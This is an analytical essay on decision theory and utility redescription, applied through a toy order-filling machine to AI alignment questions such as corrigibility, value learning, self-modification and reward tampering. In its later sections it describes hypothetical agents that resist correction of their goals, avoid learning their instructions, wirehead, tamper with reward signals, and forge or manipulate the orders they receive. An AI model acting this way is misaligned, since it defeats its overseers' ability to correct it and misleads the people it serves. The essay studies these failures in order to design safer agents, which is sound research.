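John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) contains the best-known argument for limiting redescription. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs it. A traveller named Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate Transitivity. Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying home. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. With four outcomes the cycle disappears:

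home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering.

Broome worries that if any difference between two situations can make them different outcomes, any cycle of preferences can be explained away, and Transitivity never rules out a pattern of choices. He suggests two remedies. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires the agent to be indifferent between two of them when no difference between them could justify a preference. If it is irrational for Maurice to care which trip he turned down, both remedies rule out his preferences.

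Under Broome's rule, the single function for the workshop is acceptable if it can be rational to care whether the products match the order. This seems rational when customers want what they ask for, since a customer who wanted bowls has no use for 10 cups. It is harder to accept when a customer misspeaks and the machine makes cups that nobody wants. Someone who thinks a mere word can't justify a preference would have to treat cups that were ordered and cups that weren't as the same outcome, and likewise for bowls, which would leave the machine with no consistent ranking of the two products.

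Broome directed his argument against followers of Hume who hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. Both of his remedies declare some single preferences irrational, so these Humeans can't adopt them. In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier hopes to show that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and he finds the Humean view attractive. His answer to Broome, as Mamou reports it, is to ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turned down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational, even if a philosopher could easily invent an excuse for them.

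Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather stay home having turned down Rome or go mountaineering, a comparison that nobody can offer him as a choice. If he would rather stay home, his view of staying home depends on the alternative, since he prefers mountaineering to staying home when the mountains are what he would be turning down.

Mamou argues that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient. A second traveller, Mauricette, has the same cycle, but hers arises because going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. The alternative changes her opinion of Rome but not of staying home, so she fails the test, which is about staying home. A third traveller, Alanis, shares Mauricette's reason but also happens to prefer staying home to mountaineering when what she turned down was Rome. That preference lets her pass the test, but it doesn't explain her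 cycle.

The workshop machine is a case like Mauricette's. With raw counts, it prefers 10 cups under "cups" to 10 cups under "bowls". With the offset of 10, it is indifferent between the two, and the instruction matters to it only when it makes bowls. If a test covered only cups, the first function would pass and the second would fail, even though the machine fills the same orders with either, so a fair test has to cover every product. Mamou thinks it implausible that people must check all such comparisons before they count as rational, but if a machine computes its utility from a table, a programmer can read the comparisons from that table.

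Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory takes as given a description of everything the agent cares about, then tests whether the agent's preferences are consistent. Maurice may claim that three outcomes cover everything he cares about or that four do, but not both. Mamou would like a separate theory to determine which descriptions are admissible. This protects the Humean from Broome's charge that decision theory is empty, but moves the disagreement to that separate theory, which nobody has yet supplied.

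He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. In that theory, the value of a coarse outcome is the average value of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. With raw counts, the value of making 10 cups is

P("cups" | 10 cups) · 10 + P("bowls" | 10 cups) · 0.

If the machine always obeys, it makes cups only after hearing "cups", and the coarse outcome has a value of 10. If it makes cups whatever it hears, and the two words are equally likely, the value is 5. The coarse outcome's value comes from the values of the finer ones and changes with the machine's expectations. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is entitled to his finer description either.

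### A function that any behaviour maximizes

The worry about emptiness becomes a proof if outcomes can include everything that happens. Let a history h be a complete record of the world, with every instruction and every action in it. Take any rule π that says what the machine does at each point, given the record so far, and define

U_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

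A machine that follows π is certain to get 1, the maximum. This still holds if π includes coin tosses, provided the function gives 1 to every history that π might produce. A machine that obeys orders maximizes a function of this kind, and so does a machine that makes cups on Mondays and smashes them on Tuesdays.

Decision theorists have worried about this for decades. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa, who complained in a 1968 discussion of redescription that "no longer is zero the same as zero". According to Byrnes's post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Rohin Shah made the point about AI systems in 2018.

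The proof depends on choosing the outcomes after seeing the behaviour. If we choose them first, the theory can fail. The machine could respond to the two words in four ways: make what the speaker named, make the other product, always make cups, or always make bowls. A function over products alone, with no ties, fits only the last two. A function over pairs of instruction and product can fit all four, so it doesn't constrain how the machine responds to the words. It still rules out, for instance, a machine that obeys on Mondays and disobeys on Tuesdays, unless that machine is indifferent between the products. Each fact we add to the outcome removes another such prediction.

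We can also use a utility function to predict choices we haven't seen. Suppose the machine has made 10 cups rather than 30 bowls after "cups", and now it can make 12 cups. From the cup function, we can predict that it will make 12. We can't predict this from U_π, because to define U_π for the new case we must already know what π does there. The objection is decisive against someone who offers the existence of some utility function as evidence that an agent has goals, but much weaker against someone who commits to a particular function over a short list of facts.

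Baccelli and Mongin set a stricter standard, asking whether a redescription still works when developed with the ordinary tools of decision theory. Their main example of failure is the Allais paradox. Many people would take 100 million francs for certain over a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10 per cent chance of 500 million over an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. No utility function over money fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 · u(100) to be greater than 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

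The usual redescription adds regret to the outcome of winning nothing in the first lottery. But standard theories of regret compare what the agent got with what the other option would have paid in the same state. Those differences are identical in the two problems, so the theories predict the same choice in both. Disappointment depends instead on how a prize compares with the lottery's expected payment. Winning nothing falls short by 139 million in the first case and by 50 million in the second, which can explain the two choices. However, a theory that compares prizes across states in this way violates the axiom that the redescription was supposed to protect. Baccelli and Mongin find that redescription works best for Ellsberg's paradox, about bets on urns with unknown contents, where it helps to describe the states more finely.

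The philosopher Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and constrain the utility function. He grants that it may be more convenient for some purposes to define utility over material goods only and revise the rule.

In the workshop, some of the gain from redescription is trivial. Savage's axiom requires the same ranking of outcomes in every state, but "10 cups, when the speaker asked for cups" can occur in only one state, so there are no rankings to compare. The single function does have testable consequences, though. If the machine prefers the cup tool when the two orders are equally likely, it must still prefer it when "cups" becomes more likely. If it switched to the bowl tool and its tastes hadn't changed, the single function would be wrong.

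### Paying a cent to swap

The choice of outcomes also determines whether we can exploit the machine. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that leaves the agent with the goods it started with but less money. Suppose the machine holds a cup. The speaker says "bowls", and the machine pays a cent to swap the cup for a bowl. Then the speaker says "cups", and the machine pays another cent to swap back, which leaves it with its original cup and two cents less.

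Suppose a product that matches the order is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth 0, and each cent spent subtracts 0.01. We can count only the product the machine holds at the end, when the order is for cups, or we can count how well the machine meets each order while that order is in force.

| What the machine does | Only the final product counts | Each order counts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cup | 1 | 1 |
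| Swaps once and keeps the bowl | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Swaps and swaps back | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The sequence of trades alone is not enough to tell whether the swaps are wasteful. If a customer collects the product only at the end of the day, the two swaps waste two cents. If one customer uses the bowl in the morning and another uses the cup in the afternoon, the same swaps provide a service worth 0.98 more than keeping the cup.

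A machine that uses the family can lose money by the standards of both its functions. Suppose each function counts only the final product, and the machine acts on whichever function is in force without expecting a change. It makes the first swap under the bowl function and the second under the cup function. It ends with the cup and two cents less, which both functions rank below keeping the cup all along. If the machine foresees the second order, it refuses the first swap, because paying for a bowl that it will give back doesn't increase its utility under the bowl function.

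Foresight helps a machine with the single function too. When only the final product counts and the swap will still be available later at the same price, the machine should wait for the last order. But suppose it can get a bowl only now and can swap back at any time. Let q be the probability that the order changes back to "cups". Swapping now has an expected utility of 1 − 0.01 − 0.01q, since the machine pays for the second swap only if the order changes. Keeping the cup has an expected utility of q. The machine should take the bowl unless it is more than about 98 per cent sure that the order will change. If the order does change, the machine loses two cents, as in the pump, but both swaps were sensible when it made them. When each order counts separately, foresight makes no difference and the machine should pay for both swaps.

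Byrnes gives a similar reading of an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 post *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This looks self-defeating if he cares about which pizza he ends up eating. But he may not care about pizza at all, and may be paying because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

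We can often tell these explanations apart by making an offer outside the cycle. A customer who enjoys the waiter's errands should also pay to send him for a glass of water. In the workshop, we can offer the swap without changing the order. A machine whose goal is to match the order will refuse, while one that gets utility from swapping will pay.

### Future states and histories in AI alignment

Byrnes uses the pizza example to distinguish two kinds of preference. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing what the world would be like after each one is finished, usually long after. An agent with other kinds of preference can also care about what happens along the way.

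On this definition, an instruction that leaves no trace can't matter to an agent that cares only about future states. Ten cups on a shelf are the same future state whichever word the speaker used years earlier. The agent could count a trace of the instruction, such as a written order or a satisfied customer, but then it cares about the trace rather than the instruction itself, so a written order that someone altered afterwards would count as much as the original.

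The distinction matters to Byrnes because of corrigibility, which is an agent's readiness to let people switch it off or change its goals, without resisting or provoking them to do it. He doubts that preferences purely over future states can produce this. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and scores each plan on whether there will be many paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control. The first criterion concerns only a future state, but the second also covers the time before it. An AI could satisfy "humans will end up in control" by taking power now and giving it back much later, but humans would not have remained in control. The AI then combines the two scores, for example as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

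An agent of this kind can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because they don't require an outcome to be a physical fact about the future, such as a number of paperclips. An outcome can include historical facts, such as which options the agent gave up, whether it took the default action, or how it treated its operators. The function over pairs of instruction and product already does this on a small scale. But including history raises the same problem as U_π, since we can't predict anything from the argument that advanced agents will behave like utility maximizers until we specify what they have preferences about. A more complicated preference may also be harder to train into a machine.

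A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that formal work on corrigibility had already defined preferences over more than future states. One paper defined its reward function on histories, and another defined utility on an action, an observation and a second action, which was the whole history of its three-step scenario. The commenter suggests that preferences over future states were a simplification for thought experiments and had never limited the research. Byrnes accepts the correction about these papers, but maintains that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expected powerful AI systems to care purely about long-term results. Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect such systems to have preferences about the distant future, and wants them to have other preferences as well. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares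 about human control.

Another commenter disagreed, and thought that Yudkowsky and Soares defined utility over whole worlds. The commenter also called the proposal far too abstract and asked Byrnes to write it down as mathematics, in a toy environment simple enough for others to look for flaws. The cups-and-bowls machine is easy to write down this way, because there are only two words and anyone can count the products. "Humans will remain in control" is much harder to turn into a function over histories. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the concept as people learn theirs, from books and videos, but he calls it an important, hard and open question what the AI would do in unfamiliar situations where the concept breaks down.

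## How the agent should plan before it hears the instruction

If outcomes include the instruction, the machine can rank its plans before it knows what the instruction is. One of the first things it can decide is whether to learn the instruction. Suppose the speaker has already written "cups" or "bowls" on a slip of paper, with equal probability, and left it on the workbench. The machine can read the slip without penalty and then fill the order, or it can start work without reading it. It obviously should read the slip, but one natural way of calculating expected utility leads it not to.

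### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong described this mistake in a post called *Cake, or death!*, named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions. One assigns 1 to every cake the agent gives someone, and the other assigns 1 to every death. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is better without losing any utility. The programmer's answer will settle the question, and the agent knows that it will act on that answer.

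Before it asks, the agent gives each function half the weight, so it values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it will produce the three deaths, for a value of 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce the cake or the deaths, so the expected value, using the same weights, is 1/2 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 1.5 = 1. Because this is less than 1.5, the agent doesn't ask.

The same thing happens in the workshop if the machine scores its plans by an equal mixture of the cup and bowl functions. With raw counts, 10 cups are worth 5 under the mixture and 30 bowls are worth 15. Reading the slip and obeying it is then worth 1/2 · 5 + 1/2 · 15 = 10, while making bowls without reading it is worth 15, so the machine doesn't read the slip. Under the single function, making bowls without reading the slip is still worth 15, because there is an even chance that the order is for bowls. But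 reading the slip and obeying it has an expected utility of 20, so the machine reads it.

Armstrong's correction has the same effect. Let p(C(u) | w) be the probability that u is the correct utility function in world w. An agent with evidence e should choose the action a that maximizes

Σ_w p(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · p(C(u) | w).

The naive agent instead uses p(C(u) | e, a), which is how likely u seems before the agent knows which world it is in. In the world where it asked and the programmer answered "cake", the cake function is certainly correct, so the cake is worth 1, but the naive agent values it at 0.5. Three deaths are worth 3 in the world where the programmer answered "death", so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. When an answer settles the question, p(C(u) | w) is always 1 or 0, like the indicator in the formula that combines a family of utility functions into one. Using p(C(u) | w) is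 not enough if the agent can predict the answer, since it may then avoid asking to keep an easier goal.

### Averaging too early

To see what goes wrong in general, let x(s) be the product that the machine plans to make after signal s, and let p_s be the probability of that signal. The mixture and the single function give the plan these expected utilities:

Mixture: Σ_s p_s · Σ_i p_i · u_i(x(s))

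Single function: Σ_s p_s · u_s(x(s))

The mixture averages over the signals twice. When the slip reads "cups" and the machine makes 10 cups, the inner sum counts them at only half their value, as if the order were still equally likely to be for bowls. The two formulas give the same value only for plans that ignore the signal, which is why both assign 15 to making bowls without reading the slip.

The mixture ranks products without regard to whether they match the order. For a machine that uses it, reading the slip amounts to accepting a lottery over products, and no lottery can be better than the product the machine already ranks highest. The machine therefore never gains by reading, whatever scales we choose. If we measure fractions of a full order, both products have utility 1/2 under the mixture, so the machine is indifferent to reading the slip. With raw counts, it would give up as much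 as 5 units of utility to avoid learning its order, while a machine with the single function would give up as much as 5 to learn it. Free information can't hurt the machine with the single function, because it could still do whatever it would have done without reading the slip.

The same error affects which tool the machine takes in the morning. Let p be the probability that the order is "cups". For a machine that will obey its order, the single function ranks the cup tool (4 extra cups) above the bowl tool (6 extra bowls) when p is above 0.6. The mixture counts each probability twice, comparing p² · 4 with (1 − p)² · 6, so it ranks the cup tool higher when p is above about 0.55. If p is 0.58, a machine that uses the mixture takes the cup tool, although the bowl tool is better.

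Armstrong attributes the problem to the agent ranking its future actions by its current utility function, even though it expects that function to change. Learning ordinary facts doesn't cause this problem. Someone who hates getting wet has no reason to avoid the weather forecast, because the forecast won't change how they feel about rain. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* also lists refusing to learn among the failures of agents that learn their reward function as they go.

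### Four ways to plan for a change

An agent that follows a series of instructions has to plan for a utility function that may change several times. Heinisch's 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares ways of doing this. She started with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. She replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over histories, and imagined a screen that shows the agent its current function, which can change at each step.

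Heinisch considered three agents. The present-function agent maximizes the function now on the screen and acts as if that function will stay there. The summing agent adds up the utility of every step, using the function on the screen at that step. The hindsight agent judges the whole history by the function that will be on the screen at the end. A commenter proposed a fourth, the predicting agent, which judges the future by its present function but expects to use later functions for its later choices.

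A game from the comments on *universal agents and utility functions* helps show the differences. An agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. It knows in advance that its utility function will change between the two moves.

| Sequence | Function at the first move | Function at the second move |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

The present-function agent wants AA, so it sends A. By the second move its function has changed, so it sends B and ends up with AB, the worst sequence under its original function. The predicting agent works backwards from the second move, when it will send B whatever it sends now. By its current function, sending A now would lead to AB, worth −1, and sending B would lead to BB, worth 1, so it sends B.

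The hindsight agent aims for AB from the start, because the final function assigns AB a utility of 10. The summing agent does the same if the game yields utility only at the end, when the second function applies.

These two agents come apart when there is something to gain at each step. Suppose the morning's order is for cups, the afternoon's is for bowls, and the machine knows both. The clay for bowls arrives at noon. In the morning the machine can either make 10 cups or prepare for the afternoon, when it will be able to make 10 cups or 30 bowls. Preparation adds either 12 cups to an afternoon batch of cups or 6 bowls to an afternoon batch of bowls. Here is how each agent scores its options in the morning, using raw counts:

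| Agent | Make 10 cups | Prepare for cups | Prepare for bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-function | 20 | 22 | 10 |
| Predicting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Summing | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Hindsight | 30 | 30 | 36 |

The present-function agent wastes the morning preparing to make cups, then makes bowls in the afternoon. The hindsight agent prepares for bowls and leaves the morning's customer with nothing. The other two agents make the cups, but their reasons differ because the predicting agent places no value on the bowls it will make later.

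If preparation added 15 bowls instead of 6, the summing agent would prepare for bowls too, because 45 is more than 40. But if it measured output in fractions of a full order, it would still make the cups, since 1 + 1 is more than 45/30. The summing agent has to put cups and bowls on one scale even though it knows both orders. The other three need only one function at a time to make this decision.

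### The Simpleton's Gambit

Heinisch rejected the present-function agent because it plans for opportunities it predictably won't take. She rejected the hindsight agent because it would wirehead whenever it could, which here means replacing its goal with a trivially easy one. That left the summing agent, and she invited readers to find its flaws.

She tested for wireheading with the Simpleton's Gambit, a thought experiment by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent can have maximal utility for the rest of its existence if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action forever. The hindsight agent always accepts, because it will judge everything by the simpleton's utility function. The predicting agent refuses if its present function gives a low score to a future in which it does nothing useful.

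The summing agent compares the immediate loss with the later gain. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 a day from making cups, and the highest possible utility is 12 a day. If accepting means losing today's output, it gives up 10 today and gains 2 on every later day, so it accepts if it has more than five days left after today. A commenter objected that the summing agent would steer towards big, easy utility functions whenever it could influence which ones it got. Heinisch agreed that it would take the gambit in many cases, depending on how long it had left and how much it would lose first.

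If the agent can't avoid becoming a simpleton at the next step, the present-function agent carries on as before, and the summing agent gets as much utility as it can in the one step it has left. The hindsight agent has no basis for choosing, because the simpleton's function gives every future the same utility.

Heinisch doubted that an agent based on AIXI could plan as the predicting agent does. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, so it doesn't model how a change in its memory will affect its later choices. The commenter described the predicting agent as a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game against each other. After they worked out a formula for the predicting agent, Heinisch said it was no longer really AIXI, but that she liked it.

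### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The gambit lets the agent influence its future utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what different agents do when they can rewrite their utility functions at any time. In the paper's model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function (or policy) it will use at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1.

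"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three ways of valuing the future. The hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have then, much like Heinisch's summing agent. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will continue, as the present-function agent does. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function but accounts for how a modification would change its later choices, so it is a version of the predicting agent.

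A hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that always returns 1. This gives it a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the highest total it could get. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and may be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself because it expects to act in the same way whatever it does to its own code, so it might damage itself by accident. A present-function machine in the workshop would be indifferent to reading the slip for the same reason. If its current function is the half-and-half mixture, it expects to make bowls whether or not it reads the slip, and values both plans at 15. The naive cake-or-death agent knows it will obey, which makes it a predicting agent with the mixture as its present function.

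Only the realistic agent is safe from harmful changes to its own goals. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The realistic agent declines, because its future self would then have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard showed that an agent will keep its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase value by its present standards. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that restriction. They proved that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function. Their theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches. It also doesn't rule out interference with the agent's inputs, so the chess player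 might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

The same stability is a problem if the original function was wrong, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It is also a problem for value learning if learning means replacing the initial function as evidence comes in, because a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. This is a more drastic version of refusing to ask about cake or death.

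Whether this happens in the workshop depends on which function the machine starts with. If it starts with the cup function and the word "bowls" would replace that function, the machine has a reason to avoid hearing the word. If it starts with the single function over pairs, "bowls" is an observation that leaves the function unchanged. The designer then benefits from the theorem, because a machine that keeps this function continues to follow orders. The machine would resist only a change to the single function, such as new code that made it produce plates when someone said "cups". The LessWrong post *updating utility functions* aims for a similar agent, one that looks for information about its indirectly specified utility function but resists attempts to move it away from that specification.

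Programmers have also built agents with a family of separate functions and a rule for selecting among them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. A post about that work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describes an agent with one value function for diamonds, another for rocks, and a parameter that determines which one it maximizes. The agent collected less reward than a standard learner, but did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds. However, it could still switch to collecting rocks if it accidentally pushed a block that changed the parameter.

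### Judging one time by the values of another

To describe all these agents in one notation, let v(r, t) be the utility that the function in force at time r assigns to what happens at time t. At time k, the present-function and predicting agents both add up v(k, t) over the remaining steps, and differ only in what they expect to happen. The summing agent adds up v(t, t), and the hindsight agent adds up v(m, t), where m is the last step.

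Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, builds this separation of times into a utility function with three arguments: the history from which an AI learned its model of the world, the history that determines whose values count, and the history to be judged. To compute the utility, the AI simulates people as they are at the second history, lets them explore a simulation of the third, asks them to rate that third history from 0 to 1, and averages their ratings.

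Hibbard sets the second argument to the present, so the AI uses present people's ratings of the future. If it used people's future ratings, it could raise its score by altering people so that they were easier to please, but it can't change what present people would think of that future.

But people's values change for good reasons too, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values. He asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore has to relearn human values periodically, whether or not this is optimal under its current utility function. The proof that agents preserve their goals doesn't apply, because the update is part of the AI's definition rather than an action it chooses.

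This leaves open how the AI should plan between updates. If it assumes that its present function will last, it can waste effort, as the present-function agent did in the workshop. If it foresees the update, it has a reason to prevent its later self from undoing its work, just as the predicting agent sent B to limit what its successor could do. Even if the AI can't refuse the update, it still has an incentive to work around it.

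*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in. The paper's "real-time reward" is the sum of v(t, t), as in the summing agent. Its "initial reward" is the sum of v(0, t), which evaluates everything using the person's first state of mind. Once a designer chooses one utility function over entire histories, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single goal. But including the person's state of mind in the description of the world doesn't determine which function the designer should choose.

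Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. In the workshop, the speaker might say "cups, and ignore me if I change my mind", and later say "bowls". We can write a single function that rewards following the first instruction or one that rewards following the latest, and both include everything the speaker said. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling such conflicts and find that each either encourages the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful.

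### Which agents have one fixed function

The summing and hindsight agents can each be described by one fixed utility function over histories. This is possible because the screen is part of what the agent observes, so a complete history h includes the signal at every step. If s_t is the signal at step t and h_t is the history up to that point, the functions are:

Summing agent: U(h) = Σ_t u_{s_t}(h_t)

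Hindsight agent: U(h) = u_{s_m}(h)

The first formula requires that later events cannot change the utility of a step. The utility of past steps is then constant, so the agent can ignore it when making a new decision. If the machine receives only one instruction and makes only one batch, both formulas reduce to the single function over pairs of signal and result.

No fixed utility function represents the choices of the present-function agent or the predicting agent. Suppose that before the first move of the two-step game, we let the agent bind itself to either AA or AB. Its utility function will still change between the moves, but it will have to complete the sequence it chose. Both agents choose AA, because their first function assigns 10 to AA and −1 to AB. Now suppose that we leave the agent free and it has already sent A. It then sends B, choosing AB over AA. No fixed function over the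 four sequences can rank AA above AB and also AB above AA. Adding the signals to the outcomes doesn't help, because the signals are the same in every case.

One could still save the claim by counting "AA, bound in advance" and "AA, chosen freely" as different outcomes, but nothing in the game gives the agent a reason to care about the difference. The new description would serve only to fit the behaviour, like the function that assigns 1 to every history in which a machine does what it actually does.

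The predicting agent would also give up utility to be bound to AA. At the first move, it values being bound at 10 and playing freely at 1, so it would give up as much as 9. An agent that maximizes one fixed function in this game has no reason to give up anything, since if left free it will later choose what it now wants itself to choose. The present-function agent wouldn't give up anything either, but only because it wrongly expects to send A twice.

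The summing and hindsight agents are therefore consistent over time, in the sense that they carry out their plans and don't want to restrict their later choices. The predicting agent also carries out its plan, but would have preferred a different one if it could have trusted itself to follow it. But a fixed utility function doesn't guarantee consistency. Another commenter on Heinisch's post pointed out that AIXI looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the end of this window can move as time passes. AIXI may therefore abandon an earlier plan when later steps enter the window, even if its goal hasn't changed.

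If a designer wants the machine to ask for its order, prepare sensibly and then obey, the single function works better than planning by the mixture or by whichever function is in force at the time. Another option is to aggregate the agent's present function with those it may have later. A drawback of the single function is that it makes the machine prefer some orders to others. With raw counts, for example, it would rather receive an order for bowls.

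## What happens when the agent can influence the instruction

With raw counts, the workshop machine expects a utility of 20 if it listens to the speaker and obeys. Suppose it can forge the instruction, for instance by playing a recording of the speaker saying "bowls". If the word defines the goal regardless of its source, the machine can forge the instruction and make 30 bowls for a utility of 30, so it would give up as much as 10 to do so. It would forge the instruction even if that used up the clay for nine of the bowls, since 21 is still more than 20. If it learns that the speaker is about to say "cups", forging raises its utility from 10 to 30, so it would give up as much as 20.

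The single utility function that made the machine read its order also gives it a motive to influence that order. An order for bowls was always worth more to the machine, but this didn't matter while the machine couldn't change the order written on the slip. A designer could adjust the function so that both orders are worth the same to the machine, or change which fact the machine's goal depends on.

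An agent can influence an instruction in subtler ways than forging it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists several, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until that person is tired, or asking a leading question. Most people may answer two versions of a moral problem differently even when the versions are formally alike, so an agent that generalizes from examples could present whichever version suits it.

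### Avoiding a predictable answer

An agent may also avoid asking for an instruction. In Armstrong's cake-or-death example, an agent that uses the corrected formula asks its programmer, because asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 1.5. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer would answer "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, the two utility functions keep their equal weights and making three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. *Cake, or death!* calls this the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. If the agent could instead make three cakes or one death, it would be eager to ask and would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

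The flaw is that the agent changes its mind when it hears the answer, but not when it works out what the answer would be. Ordinary beliefs don't behave this way. If an agent expects to observe either o or its opposite, the average of its later probabilities for a hypothesis h is

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not o) · P(not o) = P(h),

which is its present probability. Armstrong wants the same to hold for the probability that a utility function u is correct. For every function u and every action a,

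E[p(C(u)) | a] = p(C(u)).

He calls this "conservation of expected correctness". Asking a question can move the probability of the cake function from 1/2 to 0 or 1, as long as both answers are equally likely. But an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give the cake function probability 1, so three deaths have no value to it whether or not it asks. Forging an order for bowls violates the condition because it raises the probability of the bowl function from 1/2 to 1.

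One reader of the post thought the problem came from how Armstrong defined a world. If a world specifies what would happen after each thing the agent might do, it includes the programmer's answer even if nobody asks, and an agent that knows the answer knows which function is correct. Armstrong's worlds include only what actually happens, so a world where nobody asks has no answer. In the workshop, this is the difference between the word on the slip and the word the machine has read. If the machine's goal depends on the word on the slip, the machine has no reason to leave the slip unread.

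The condition doesn't cover statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it starts. With equal weights on cake and death, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the correct goal is whichever is harder. After hearing this, the agent will make one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not hear the statement. The condition still holds, because cake and death are equally likely to be harder, so each utility function has a probability of 1/2 both before and after the statement. Armstrong named this the ultra-sophisticated cake-or-death problem.

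The statement does change the probability that cake is correct given that cake is easy, from 1/2 to 0. Armstrong therefore extends the condition to every fact h:

E[p(C(u) | h, a)] = p(C(u) | h).

An agent that meets this condition and expects the source's statement already treats the hard thing as correct, so it gains nothing by avoiding the statement. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. An agent that meets the condition also wants to learn about its values only to make better decisions. If a designer adds a separate wish to learn about them, the agent may avoid anyone whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of what it has learned.

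### The instruction as evidence

A simpler way to get the same protection is to make the goal depend on a fact the machine cannot change and treat the instruction as evidence about that fact. Suppose each customer privately wants either cups or bowls, with equal probability, and the machine's utility counts only the product the customer wants. A forged "bowls" now gives the machine no evidence about the customer's wish, because the machine knows it forged the instruction. Its best option is then to make bowls, which has an expected utility of 1/2 · 30 = 15. Following a speaker who always reports the customer's wish correctly still has an expected utility of 20.

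Whether the machine obeys now depends on r, the probability that the word is right. As in the earlier example of an unreliable word, it obeys "cups" only if r is above 0.75 and "bowls" only if r is above 0.25. When r is above 0.75, listening is worth 1/2 · 10r + 1/2 · 30r = 20r. When r is between 0.25 and 0.75, the machine makes bowls whatever it hears, so listening is worth 15, the same as forging.

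| What the machine does | The word defines the goal | The word is evidence and always right | The word is evidence and right 70 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens, then does what looks best | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Forges "bowls" | 30 | 15 | 15 |

In the last column, a customer who wants cups never gets them, and the machine wouldn't give up anything to prevent the speaker's instruction from being forged. The machine's prior beliefs also matter. If it expects only a quarter of customers to want cups, it obeys "cups" only when r is above 0.9.

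Treating the word as evidence makes the offsets harmless again, since the machine can't change what the customer wants. The scales still matter, because a poor choice can make the machine ignore one of its instructions. If the machine instead counts fractions of a full order and both wishes are equally likely, it obeys either word whenever r is above 0.5.

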